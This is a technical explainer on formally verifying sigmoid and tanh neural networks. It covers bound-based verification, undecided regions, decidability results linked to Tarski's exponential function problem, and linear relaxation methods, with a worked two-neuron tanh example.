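# Formal verification of neural networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, and what is done with undecided regions

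## What a verifier is asked and the three answers it can give

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a whole region of inputs and tries to prove that some property of a trained network's output holds at every point in it. Ordinary testing checks only chosen inputs, and even a short interval of one real-valued input contains infinitely many. Most early work dealt with networks made of straight-line pieces. Networks built on the sigmoid and tanh functions are harder to verify because those functions have no straight segments. Verifiers have to enclose them in approximate bounds, and for some regions the approximation doesn't settle whether the property holds.

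### The network and its activation functions

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and puts the result through a fixed function of one variable, the activation function. The last layer usually stops at the weighted sum. Three of the most common activation functions, as Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, list them, are:

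- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- sigmoid: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
- tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs. Each neuron is linear once the sign of its input is fixed, so a ReLU network has a finite, though enormous, number of linear cases, and a program with enough time can check them all.

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. Its slope at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which peaks at 1/4 when x = 0. Its second derivative, σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), is positive to the left of zero and negative to the right, so the curve bends upward before its inflection point at x = 0 and downward after it. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function and Formal Proof of the Universal Approximation Theorem* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves a general formula for all the sigmoid's derivatives in Isabelle, a program that checks every step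 of a proof. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 with slope 1 − tanh²(x), which peaks at 1, also at x = 0. It is the sigmoid rescaled and shifted, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

Verification researchers call sigmoid and tanh S-shaped because they are bounded and increasing, with a single inflection point. Neither function is linear on any interval, so a verifier cannot split them into linear cases as it can with ReLU. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) identifies only a handful of techniques that handle S-shaped functions, all of which replace the function with a conservative approximation.

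### Turning a question into one number

A question to a verifier consists of a network, a region of inputs, and a property of the outputs. The region is usually a box, meaning one interval for each input.

The most studied property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the label a classifier gives it. A typical question in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) is whether a network gives the same label to every image made by raising or lowering each pixel of a given image by at most 0.012, about three of the 255 brightness steps. These images form a box, which for a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, one per pixel.

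Verifying a controller is different because the network's output affects the physical system's next state, which is then fed back into the network, so the verifier has to analyse the whole loop. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes a benchmark in which a network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons steers one spacecraft toward another. Each position coordinate starts anywhere between 70 and 106, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28. The speed must stay within a limit of 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance between the spacecraft at each of 40 time steps.

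Both questions can be put in the same form using a margin function f, built from the network and the property so that f(x) is positive exactly where the property holds. For robustness, f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adds one layer to the network to compute these differences. For the spacecraft, f is the speed limit minus the highest speed at any of the time steps. The margin is the smallest value of f over the region, and the property is true if the margin is positive.

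The margin can be very thin. In the spacecraft benchmark, the starting corner nearest the target is at a distance of 98.99, where the speed limit is 0.4033. The fastest permitted starting speed is 0.3960, so the margin is at most 0.0074 even before the controller acts.

In practice, the verifier reads the question from a file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the standard format, in which a list of inequalities constrains the inputs and outputs of a separately stored network. The inequalities describe a violation of the property, and the verifier looks for an input that satisfies them. A result of "unsat" (unsatisfiable) therefore means the property holds, and "sat" means it is false.

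A network small enough to work out by hand makes all of this concrete. It has one input x and two tanh neurons, with input weights 2 and 1 and output weights 1 and −1:

g(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), for x between 0 and 2.

The property is g(x) ≤ τ for some threshold τ, so the margin function is f(x) = τ − g(x). (A tie, f = 0, strictly speaking satisfies the property, but no answer below depends on ties unless the text mentions one.) Write t for tanh(x). Since tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²), subtracting t gives

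g = t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²).

The derivative of this with respect to t has the same sign as 1 − 4t² − t⁴, which is positive until t² = √5 − 2 and negative afterwards. The maximum therefore sits at t ≈ 0.48587, which is x ≈ 0.5306, and its value is about 0.30028. Three thresholds give three quite different questions:

| Threshold τ | Is g(x) ≤ τ on all of [0, 2]? | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Yes | 0.0097 |
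| 0.3003 | Yes, by a hair | 0.000017 |
| 0.29 | No; it fails for x between about 0.4253 and 0.6503 | −0.0103 |

No such algebra is available for a network with thousands of neurons. A verifier has to get by with bounds and searches.

### Verified, violated, undecided

To verify a property, the tool computes a lower bound L on f over the region. If L is positive, f is positive throughout the region and the property is proved. Good tools compute L by enclosing each activation function between straight lines, but a much cruder method shows the idea. Tanh is increasing, so tanh(2x) is at most tanh(4) ≈ 0.9993 on [0, 2] and tanh(x) is at least 0, which means g can't exceed 0.9993. With τ = 0.31 this gives L ≈ −0.689, which is too low to prove the property even though the true margin is positive.

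To show a violation, the tool searches the region for an input where f is not positive, then runs the real network on that input to confirm it. With τ = 0.29, x = 0.5 is such an input, since g(0.5) ≈ 0.2995. One counterexample is enough, however many other inputs satisfy the property.

When L is not positive and the search has found no counterexample, the question is undecided. This is not a weaker form of "violated", because a negative L may only reflect a poor bound, as it does for τ = 0.31. Akinwande and colleagues likewise note that an inconclusive result for a controller does not imply that the system is unsafe. They count the spacecraft's speed limit among the properties that hold, although none of the four tools in their comparison that could take the question settled it.

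A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as verified, and complete if it decides every question given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, and they point out that a search for counterexamples meets this definition if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, even though it proves nothing. Achieving both is hard, and may be impossible for sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac and colleagues showed that exact decision for networks with such activations is equivalent to a problem in logic that has been open since the 1950s.

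Verification researchers put soundness first, and the scoring of their annual contest reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an undecided question earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

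Whether a question is left undecided also depends on the verifier. König tested several verifiers on 600 robustness questions about tanh networks for handwritten digits. VeriNet, which runs on ordinary processors, settled 556, while αβ-CROWN and MN-BaB, which run on graphics processors, settled 319 between them. On 600 questions about tanh networks for small colour photographs, the graphics-processor pair settled 497 and VeriNet settled none.

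### One answer, or a map of cells

Engineers often want a map showing where in a large domain the system is safe, rather than a single answer. The usual method is to divide the domain into many small cells and run the verifier on each one. Akinwande and colleagues describe one such map for an emergency braking system, a 100 by 100 grid with distance to the obstacle on one axis and speed on the other. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided, meaning it had neither proved them safe nor found a failure in simulation.

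A cell in a map can be wholly safe, wholly unsafe, or a mix of safe and unsafe points. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a correct label for a mixed cell. For g with τ = 0.29, the failures run from 0.4253 to 0.6503. If [0, 2] is cut into 20 cells of width 0.1, the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 is wholly unsafe, its two neighbours are mixed, and the other 17 are wholly safe.

Tools differ in how they label a mixed cell, which contains both safe and unsafe points. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper bounds on the margin function over each cell. If the lower bound is at least zero, the cell is satisfying. If the upper bound is below zero, every point fails and the cell is violating. If zero lies between the bounds, the cell is unknown, so a mixed cell is always labeled unknown. *Certified Neural Approximations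 of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a procedure that marks a box as uncertifiable as soon as it finds one counterexample, so mixed and wholly unsafe boxes get the same label. The undecided shares of two maps may therefore not be comparable if the maps use different conventions.

### Four causes of "undecided"

A region can stay undecided because of loose bounds, a margin at or near zero, rounding, or lack of time. More computation helps much more with some of these causes than with others.

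Loose bounds are the most fixable of these problems. The crude method above gives an upper bound on g of 0.9993 over all of [0, 2]. On the narrow cell [0.53, 0.54], which contains the peak, the same method gives tanh(1.08) − tanh(0.53) ≈ 0.3078, which is below τ = 0.31. If the true margin is positive and the bounds tighten as cells shrink, a finite number of cells will complete the proof, though that number may be far too large for any computer to handle.

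A small margin increases the number of cells needed. Near the peak, the crude bound overshoots by about three quarters of the cell's width. For τ = 0.31, a cell there can be about 0.013 wide, but for τ = 0.3003 it has to shrink to about 0.00002, some 575 times narrower. Better bounds would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. If τ equalled the maximum of g exactly, the margin would be zero and every cell around the peak would overshoot a little, so splitting cells further would never complete the proof. The search would find no counterexample either, because none exists.

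More computing can shrink mixed cells but never eliminate them, because some cells will still contain the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With 200 cells instead of 20, the example with τ = 0.29 still has exactly two mixed cells, but they cover 1% of the domain instead of 10%. When the network has more inputs, the boundary becomes a surface, and finer cells reduce the mixed share of the domain but increase the number of mixed cells to process.

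Rounding affects verification in two ways, and more computing can fix only one of them. First, the verifier computes in floating-point numbers, which carry a fixed number of digits. A careful tool rounds every bound outward to stay sound, which makes the result slightly looser, but higher precision can reduce this effect. Second, the network in use rounds at every step, while most verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues give a simple example in which 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and as 1 in double. Verifying the ideal network in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this problem, because the proof still doesn't cover the network in use. Some verifiers do target the rounded computation, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), though Szász and colleagues know of none that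 is sound when the order of operations varies from run to run.

In the two-neuron example, single-precision rounding changes g by something like 10⁻⁷, which is less than even the margin of 0.000017. Larger networks involve many more rounding steps, and once the error is as large as the margin, whether a borderline input counts as a failure depends on the machine that runs the network. The contest therefore has a separate category, with full points, for counterexamples that violate the property only if a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed (Ladner and colleagues). With τ = 0.3003, the peak of g would fall into that category, even though the property is true there.

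Lack of time can by definition be fixed, but it is the least informative of the four causes of an unknown answer. In the contest, each question has its own time limit, and the limits for a set of questions can total at most six hours. A tool that runs out of time may have been one step from a proof, or it may have been splitting a mixed cell that no amount of splitting could settle. The bounds alone don't show which. Geng and colleagues therefore run 1,000 quick simulations before they start and fit a statistical model to the results, which predicts where f changes sign and so which unknown cells are probably mixed. The prediction only guides where the effort goes, and every verdict on a cell still comes from a sound bound.

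## Whether a sigmoid or tanh network can be decided at all

In König's comparison, VeriNet decided many tanh queries that αβ-CROWN left open, so an undecided result is often due to the tool's limits. For ReLU networks this is always true in principle, because a slow but reliable procedure can decide every query. Nobody knows whether such a procedure exists for sigmoid and tanh networks.

### The finite list behind ReLU

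If every ReLU neuron is fixed as either off (output 0) or on (output equal to input), the network becomes a linear function, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce those states. Searching those inputs for a violation is a linear program, meaning a system of linear inequalities in real unknowns, which computers solve quickly. Trying every combination of states therefore settles whether a violation exists. A ReLU network the size of the spacecraft controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, has up to 2⁵¹² combinations (about 10¹⁵⁴), so the procedure is impractical in this form, although it always ends.

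*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes a certificate that a violation exists. It consists of the state of every neuron and the index of the output condition that fails, and a checker verifies it by solving a single linear program. The certificate leaves out the violating input because including it would require a separate proof that the input has a short description. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly, so deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. The complementary problem, deciding whether no violation exists, is in co-NP.

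The search is also NP-complete, so a fast method for every ReLU network would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the standard proof, which encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three true-or-false conditions holds. With true as 1 and false as 0, 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 1 if a clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all clauses counts the satisfied ones. The inputs are real numbers and could take values such as 0.5, so the network has an extra output for each input, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. An input solves the puzzle if it reaches the full clause count with all the extra outputs at zero. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the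 original proof and traced the hardness to the number of ReLU neurons. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) showed that the problem is NP-complete even with one layer and one output.

Many questions about ReLU networks besides robustness are decidable. A formula that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants can describe a ReLU network and all its neuron values, and statements about real numbers in that language are decidable. These include nested questions such as "is there a trigger pattern that changes the label of every one of these images?" Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that the nesting makes the problem harder: with a finite set of possible trigger values, detecting such a backdoor is one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy.

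### What a curve takes away

Sigmoid and tanh neurons have no states to list, so the obvious certificate is the violating input itself, but checking that input can fail. In 2024 Wurm pointed out that the outputs of such a network need not be rational, or even algebraic (the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients), and that a computer may be unable to tell which of two outputs is larger. Computing more digits of each will eventually reveal any difference, but it can't prove that the outputs are equal.

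Tarski proved that statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable, so a network with piecewise polynomial activations is decidable even if the pieces are curved. Sigmoid and tanh use the exponential function, and whether statements stay decidable when e^x is added is Tarski's exponential function problem. Bollig's April 2026 notes give its status as unknown. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) write in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the decidability of exact questions about smooth activations depends on contested hypotheses.

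### The equivalence with Tarski's problem

Tarski's problem is the one that Isac and colleagues proved equivalent to exact verification, with one qualification about which activations the network may use.

Any algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide every sigmoid and tanh network, because each neuron can be written as an equation with exponentials. A neuron y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and a neuron y = tanh(x) becomes (e^x + e^(−x))·y = e^x − e^(−x). The rest of the network is already linear.

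The other direction has to build multiplication and the exponential out of neurons. A network's weights are constants, so a neuron can multiply a variable by a number but never by another variable. Logarithms get round this. For positive numbers, c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and y = e^x exactly when x = ln y, so it is enough to build ln. For that, Isac and colleagues need a further activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1,

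ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

The first term is ln x − ln(1 − x), the second is −(ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)), and the third is ln(1 + x), so they sum to ln x. At x = 0.5 the sum is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. The inverses of sigmoid and tanh need no extra construction, because a verification query can fix a neuron's output and leave its input unconstrained.

The remaining obstacle is that Tarski's statements can nest "for every" and "there exists", while verification only requires deciding whether a violating input exists. Every statement with e^x has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no general way to compute it. They instead use Macintyre and Wilkie's result that the conversion is computable if e^(1/(1+x²)) replaces e^x. An algorithm for the resulting "there exists" statements would then yield one for the original statements.

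The equivalence with Tarski's problem holds for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, an activation few networks use. For networks with only sigmoid or tanh, only one direction is known. Solving Tarski's problem would give a way to decide verification, but there might be another way that doesn't require solving it. Isac and colleagues list removing NLReLU as future work.

Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, proved that the training problem for networks with only sigmoid activations is equivalent to deciding "there exists" statements with the exponential. The training problem asks whether any choice of weights brings the error on a data set below a threshold. Because the weights are unknowns, the network already multiplies unknowns by unknowns, which is probably why no extra activation is needed. With sine as the activation,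 the training problem is provably undecidable.

### Networks as differential equations

*Verisig* (2018) had already worked out the easy direction, which also gives a practical method. The sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a neuron's output is the final value of the solution to a simple differential equation. Let s be the weighted sum entering the neuron, and let g(t) = σ(ts). Then g(0) = 1/2, g′ = s·g·(1 − g), and g(1) = σ(s). For tanh, g(0) = 0 and g′ = s·(1 − g²). In the two-neuron example at x = 0.5, the weighted sums are 1 and 0.5. Solving the tanh equation up to t = 1 for each sum gives 0.7616 and 0.4621, and their difference is the 0.2995 found earlier.

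*Verisig* turns a whole network into a hybrid system, which follows differential equations within a mode and jumps between modes by fixed rules. Each layer is a mode, and at t = 1 the system jumps to the next layer, computes the new weighted sums from the values it has reached, and resets the clock. This is most useful when the network steers a vehicle, because the vehicle's equations can be added to the same system and existing tools can analyse the whole loop. *Verisig* uses Flow*, which encloses all trajectories at once and can handle a few hundred neurons per layer. The network's equations contain only sums and products, but their solutions still contain e^x.

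*Verisig* also separates networks by depth. With one hidden layer, a change of variable removes the exponential. The same step solved the two-neuron example, where substituting t = tanh(x) turned g into t(1 − t²)/(1 + t²). Rescaling the inputs turns rational weights into whole numbers, and e raised to a whole-number multiple of x is a power of e^x. The network then becomes a formula in real arithmetic, which Tarski's method decides. A second hidden layer applies the exponential to the fractions produced by the first, and no law of powers simplifies the result.

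The one-layer theorem requires e raised to each bias, and to each rescaled input bound, to be rational. Stored biases are rational, and zero is the only rational number whose exponential is rational, so nonzero stored biases fail this condition. *Verisig* suggests changing the parameters slightly to meet it, but this is unnecessary. If the biases and bounds are rational, the exponentials are all whole-number powers of e^(1/D) for some positive whole number D. Tarski's method then reduces the question to the signs of finitely many polynomials at e^(1/D). Since e^(1/D) is not algebraic, none of these polynomials is zero there unless it is zero everywhere, so computing e^(1/D) to enough digits determines each sign. Verification of networks with one hidden layer is therefore decidable without changing their parameters.

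For two or more hidden layers, decidability is known only assuming Schanuel's conjecture. The conjecture is that if n numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then among those numbers and their exponentials there are n that satisfy no polynomial relation with rational coefficients. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that it implies a positive answer to Tarski's problem of whether the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable.

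Schanuel's conjecture matters even when the input region is the single point x = 1. Suppose the network is tanh(x) and the property is that its output stays below a rational threshold τ. Since tanh(1) is known to be irrational, it differs from τ, and computing enough digits always settles the question. If a second layer makes the output tanh(tanh(1)) ≈ 0.642, the conjecture implies that this number is irrational too. Without the conjecture, there is no general guarantee that the output differs from τ, and a program that compares their digits might run forever.

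### Allowing a tolerance

The problem becomes decidable if the answer may be off by a small margin. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved in 2012 that statements with bounded variables and computable functions are δ-decidable. This means that for any rational δ > 0, an algorithm correctly returns either that the statement is true or that a version made stricter by δ is false. For a verifier, the two answers are "f is positive on the whole region" and "some input has f(x) ≤ δ". If both are true, the algorithm may return either. Solvers report the second answer as δ-satisfiable. *Verisig* notes that the result covers the sigmoid.

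The proof is short for the two-neuron network. The slope of f never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so on a grid with spacing δ, every x in [0, 2] lies within δ/2 of a grid point, where f differs by at most δ/2. Suppose we compute f at each grid point with an error of at most δ/4. If every computed value is above 3δ/4, the true values at the grid points are above δ/2, and f is positive everywhere. If some computed value is 3δ/4 or less, f is at most δ at that point. With δ = 0.001 and 2,001 grid points, this method proves that f is positive everywhere for the threshold 0.31. For the threshold 0.3003, it shows only that f is at most δ at some point. The property is still true for that threshold, but proving it takes δ = 0.00001 and 200,001 points.

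A grid like this is impractical for 784 pixels because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. No other method is likely to avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding a network's highest output to within ε is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. They add that any combination of linear conditions on the outputs reduces to a condition on one output. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0 exactly when a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

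Bournez and colleagues show that even very narrow networks are this hard. Their version, δ-robust verification, takes a network N, a region of inputs, a region of bad outputs and a tolerance δ, and separates two cases:

- Yes: some input has an output within δ of the bad region.
- No: every input has an output more than 2δ from the bad region.

This is a promise problem, which means that a solver owes a correct answer only when one of the two cases applies. If the closest output is between δ and 2δ away, neither answer counts as wrong. With τ = 0.31 the bad region is every output above 0.31, and the two-neuron network comes within 0.0097 of it. The required answer then depends entirely on δ:

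| δ | 2δ | Where 0.0097 falls | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.008 | beyond 2δ | No |
| 0.006 | 0.012 | in the gap | Either |
| 0.010 | 0.020 | within δ | Yes, although the property holds |

The problem is in NP because a checker can take a proposed input, compute the output to within δ/4, and accept if the result is within 3δ/2 of the bad region. The computed distance is at most 5δ/4 in the "yes" case and more than 7δ/4 in the "no" case, so rounding can't cause a mistake in these cases. In the row with δ = 0.006, the threshold is 0.009 and the computed distance can be anywhere from 0.0082 to 0.0112, so rounding determines whether the checker accepts. If the checker would reject every input, all the true distances are above 5δ/4 and the property holds, but an acceptance may be a false alarm.

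Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard by starting from ReLU networks of width 4 (at most four neurons per layer) and approximating each layer with a smooth activation. The approximation adds two neurons per layer and shifts the output by at most δ/4, which is too little to close the gap. The problem is therefore NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU and nearly every other activation in use. With the tolerance, verifying sigmoid and tanh networks is in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying ReLU networks, whereas without it the problem may be undecidable.

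### When the question itself is the obstacle

Much less is known about exact verification. For sigmoid and tanh networks it is at least NP-hard, since an exact verifier could also solve the robust version, which is NP-hard. For networks with more than one hidden layer, every known upper bound on its difficulty depends on Schanuel's conjecture. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that for arctan and Gaussian activations, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding formulas in ordinary real arithmetic.

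Uncertain weights add another difficulty. Wurm (2026) considers faulty memory or analog hardware, where each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, and asks whether some combination of weights makes the network fail. This is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if the neurons have no activation function. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems of this difficulty, also lists neural network training, and says that training with activations such as sigmoid might not even be decidable.

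For a fixed sigmoid or tanh network on a box of inputs, the only case that may be undecidable is a margin of exactly zero. If the margin is positive, repeatedly splitting the box eventually produces a proof. If it is negative, the violating inputs fill a small region, and a search on finer and finer grids eventually finds one of them. Whether a program can always recognise a zero margin is an open question tied to Tarski's problem on real arithmetic with exponentiation. Trained weights have no reason to produce a margin of exactly zero, so this problem probably accounts for almost none of the undecided cells on a real map. It does, however, prevent a guarantee in advance that a verifier will finish.

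Tiny margins are far more common than zero ones, and they too can make a property itself hard to decide. A verifier that works to a tolerance of δ cannot reliably tell a true property with a margin below δ from a false one, however good its bounds are. Lowering δ helps only while the difference still matters for the network in use, which has its own rounding errors.

Some questions about neural network controllers are undecidable, even with ReLU. Bournez and colleagues build a ReLU network of width 4 that simulates any given computer program step by step when its output is fed back as its next input, with the program's memory stored in the digits of the inputs. Deciding whether such a loop ever reaches a bad state, with no limit on the number of steps, is equivalent to deciding whether the program ever halts, which Turing proved undecidable. The spacecraft benchmark avoids this problem because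 it covers only 40 steps.

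## How sigmoid and tanh are enclosed between straight lines

Verifiers lack exact methods for deep sigmoid and tanh networks, so they draw one straight line above each neuron's curve and one below it, over the interval of inputs the neuron can receive, and compute with the lines instead. This pair of lines is called a linear relaxation. If the property holds for everything between the lines, it holds for the network. A weighted sum of lines is again a line, so a program can carry them through the network layer by layer.

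For an interval [l, u], the relaxation step returns four numbers, a slope and an intercept for each of the two lines. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the step this way for CROWN, a widely used verification method from 2018.

### Three kinds of interval

Let s be the sigmoid or tanh, and let k = (s(u) − s(l))/(u − l) be the slope of the chord joining the ends of the curve over [l, u].

If u ≤ 0, the curve bends upward over the whole interval. The chord lies above it and every tangent lies below it, so the two lines are:

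- upper: s(l) + k(x − l)
- lower: s(d) + s′(d)(x − d), for any point d in [l, u]

If l ≥ 0, the curve bends downward, so the chord lies below it and a tangent lies above it. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the sigmoid in the same way.

If l < 0 < u, the interval contains the inflection point and needs more care. A tangent at a point d > 0 stays above the right half of the curve, but it may cut through the left half. On the left half the gap between line and curve is smallest at one of the two ends, so it is enough to check the end x = l. Moving d to the right raises the tangent's height at l. The first tangent that works is therefore the one that passes exactly through the endpoint (l, s(l)):

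s(d) − s(l) = s′(d)(d − l)

This equation has no closed-form solution, so tools solve it numerically, for example by bisection. The tangent at any point from that d to u is a valid upper line. If the curve's slope at u is at least k, the chord lies above the whole curve and serves as the upper line. The lower line is the mirror image, a tangent at some d < 0 that passes through the right endpoint, so that s(u) − s(d) = s′(d)(u − d).

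For tanh on [−1, 2], the chord's slope is 0.575, which is more than the curve's slope at either end (0.420 at −1 and 0.071 at 2), so both lines must be tangents. Solving the two equations gives tangent points d ≈ 0.458 for the upper line and d ≈ −0.770 for the lower one. Any tangent at a point between 0.458 and 2 is a valid upper line, and any tangent at a point between −1 and −0.770 is a valid lower line.

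Tools differ in which valid lines they choose. DeepPoly, a method from 2019, gives both lines the smaller of the two end slopes and runs them through the ends of the curve, according to Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*. VeriNet picks the lines that enclose the smallest area. NeWise, the tool that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built for *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, takes the tangents at the two ends in a case like this one. On [−1, 2] the three rules give:

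| Rule | Upper line | Lower line | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 0.071x + 0.823 | 0.071x − 0.691 | 1.51 |
| NeWise | 0.071x + 0.823 | 0.420x − 0.342 | 0.99 |
| Smallest area | 0.786x + 0.069 | 0.581x − 0.199 | 0.37 |

The smallest-area lines look far better, but their upper line reaches 1.64 at x = 2, where tanh is 0.964 and the other two rules are exact. Whether the smaller area or exactness at x = 2 matters more depends on the rest of the network.

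### Carrying the lines through the network

Bound propagation turns these lines into a bound on the output. To find an upper bound on some output, a tool works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with one of its lines. Use the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
3. Each line depends on the weighted sum that enters its neuron. Write that sum in terms of the layer before and collect terms.
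4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its interval makes the result largest.

A lower bound uses the opposite line at each neuron. Before computing either bound, the tool finds the interval [l, u] of every neuron by running the same backward pass from each one in turn, starting with the first layer. The total running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes.

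Here is the procedure on the two-neuron network g(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), for x in [0.43, 0.63]. The first neuron's input runs from 0.86 to 1.26 and the second's from 0.43 to 0.63, so both are on the side where the curve bends downward. The first neuron has coefficient +1 and needs its upper line. The tangent at the midpoint 1.06 gives

tanh(2x) ≤ 0.37997 + 0.76546x.

The second neuron has coefficient −1 and needs its lower line, the chord:

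tanh(x) ≥ 0.07695 + 0.76366x.

Subtracting gives g(x) ≤ 0.30302 + 0.00180x, which is at most 0.3042 on this cell. For the threshold τ = 0.31, the margin function is therefore at least 0.0058 everywhere in the cell, which proves the property there.

Plain interval arithmetic, used earlier, gives an upper bound of tanh(1.26) − tanh(0.43) ≈ 0.4457 for the same cell, which is too loose to prove the property. It combines the first neuron's value at x = 0.63 with the second neuron's value at x = 0.43, but x can't have both values at once. With the lines, x stays a variable until the last step, so the two slopes nearly cancel.

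### The error falls with the square of the width

A chord or a midpoint tangent over an interval of width w differs from the curve by at most Mw²/8, the standard error bound for straight-line approximation, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. M is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 for tanh and 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 for the sigmoid, so the error is at most about 0.096w² for tanh and 0.012w² for the sigmoid. On intervals that contain the inflection point, the line may touch the curve far from the middle of the interval, and the error can reach Mw²/2, which is still quadratic in w. The error of DeepPoly's lines is also quadratic, at most Mw².

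The overestimate from interval arithmetic shrinks only in proportion to w. The table shows upper bounds on g over cells centred on 0.53. Every cell contains the peak, so the true maximum is 0.3003 in each.

| Cell | Width | Interval arithmetic | Excess | Lines | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.33, 0.73] | 0.4 | 0.5791 | 0.2788 | 0.3157 | 0.0154 |
| [0.43, 0.63] | 0.2 | 0.4457 | 0.1455 | 0.3042 | 0.0039 |
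| [0.48, 0.58] | 0.1 | 0.3748 | 0.0745 | 0.3013 | 0.0010 |
| [0.505, 0.555] | 0.05 | 0.3380 | 0.0377 | 0.3005 | 0.0003 |

Halving a cell's width halves the excess from interval arithmetic and quarters the excess from the lines. For the very tight threshold τ = 0.3003, a cell at the peak can be about 0.013 wide with the lines but only 0.00002 wide without them, so far fewer splits are needed.

Errors accumulate in deeper networks. If the bounds on a layer's outputs are off by e, and the absolute weights into a neuron in the next layer sum to S, that neuron's input can be off by Se. The activation function multiplies this error by at most its maximum slope, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The error can therefore grow at every layer when S is above 1 for tanh or above 4 for the sigmoid. Wider input intervals also make the enclosing lines looser, which adds more error. Backward substitution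 reduces this growth by letting terms cancel before it chooses the lines, but doesn't eliminate it.

Müller and colleagues say that errors can grow exponentially with depth. In their tests on handwritten digits, DeepPoly verified 38 of 100 images on a 6×100 tanh network, but only 18 on a 9×100 one with the same perturbation size. On the corresponding sigmoid networks, the number rose from 30 to 38, so depth isn't the only factor. Training and the sizes of the weights presumably matter too.

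### Choosing better lines

Many of the early improvements came from new rules for choosing the two lines, usually to fit each curve more closely. To test whether this helps, Zhang and colleagues measured the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which a tool can prove that the label stays the same, on 20 sigmoid networks. VeriNet had the larger average radius on 13 networks and a rival tool, DeepCert, had the larger one on the other 7, but most of the differences were in the fourth decimal place.

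They also give a small network with two inputs that is robust on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The smallest-area lines bound its margin function between −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails. Tangents at the ends of each curve look much looser when drawn, but they give bounds of 0.177 and 5.817, and the proof succeeds. A search over all valid lines gives bounds of 0.307 and 5.693.

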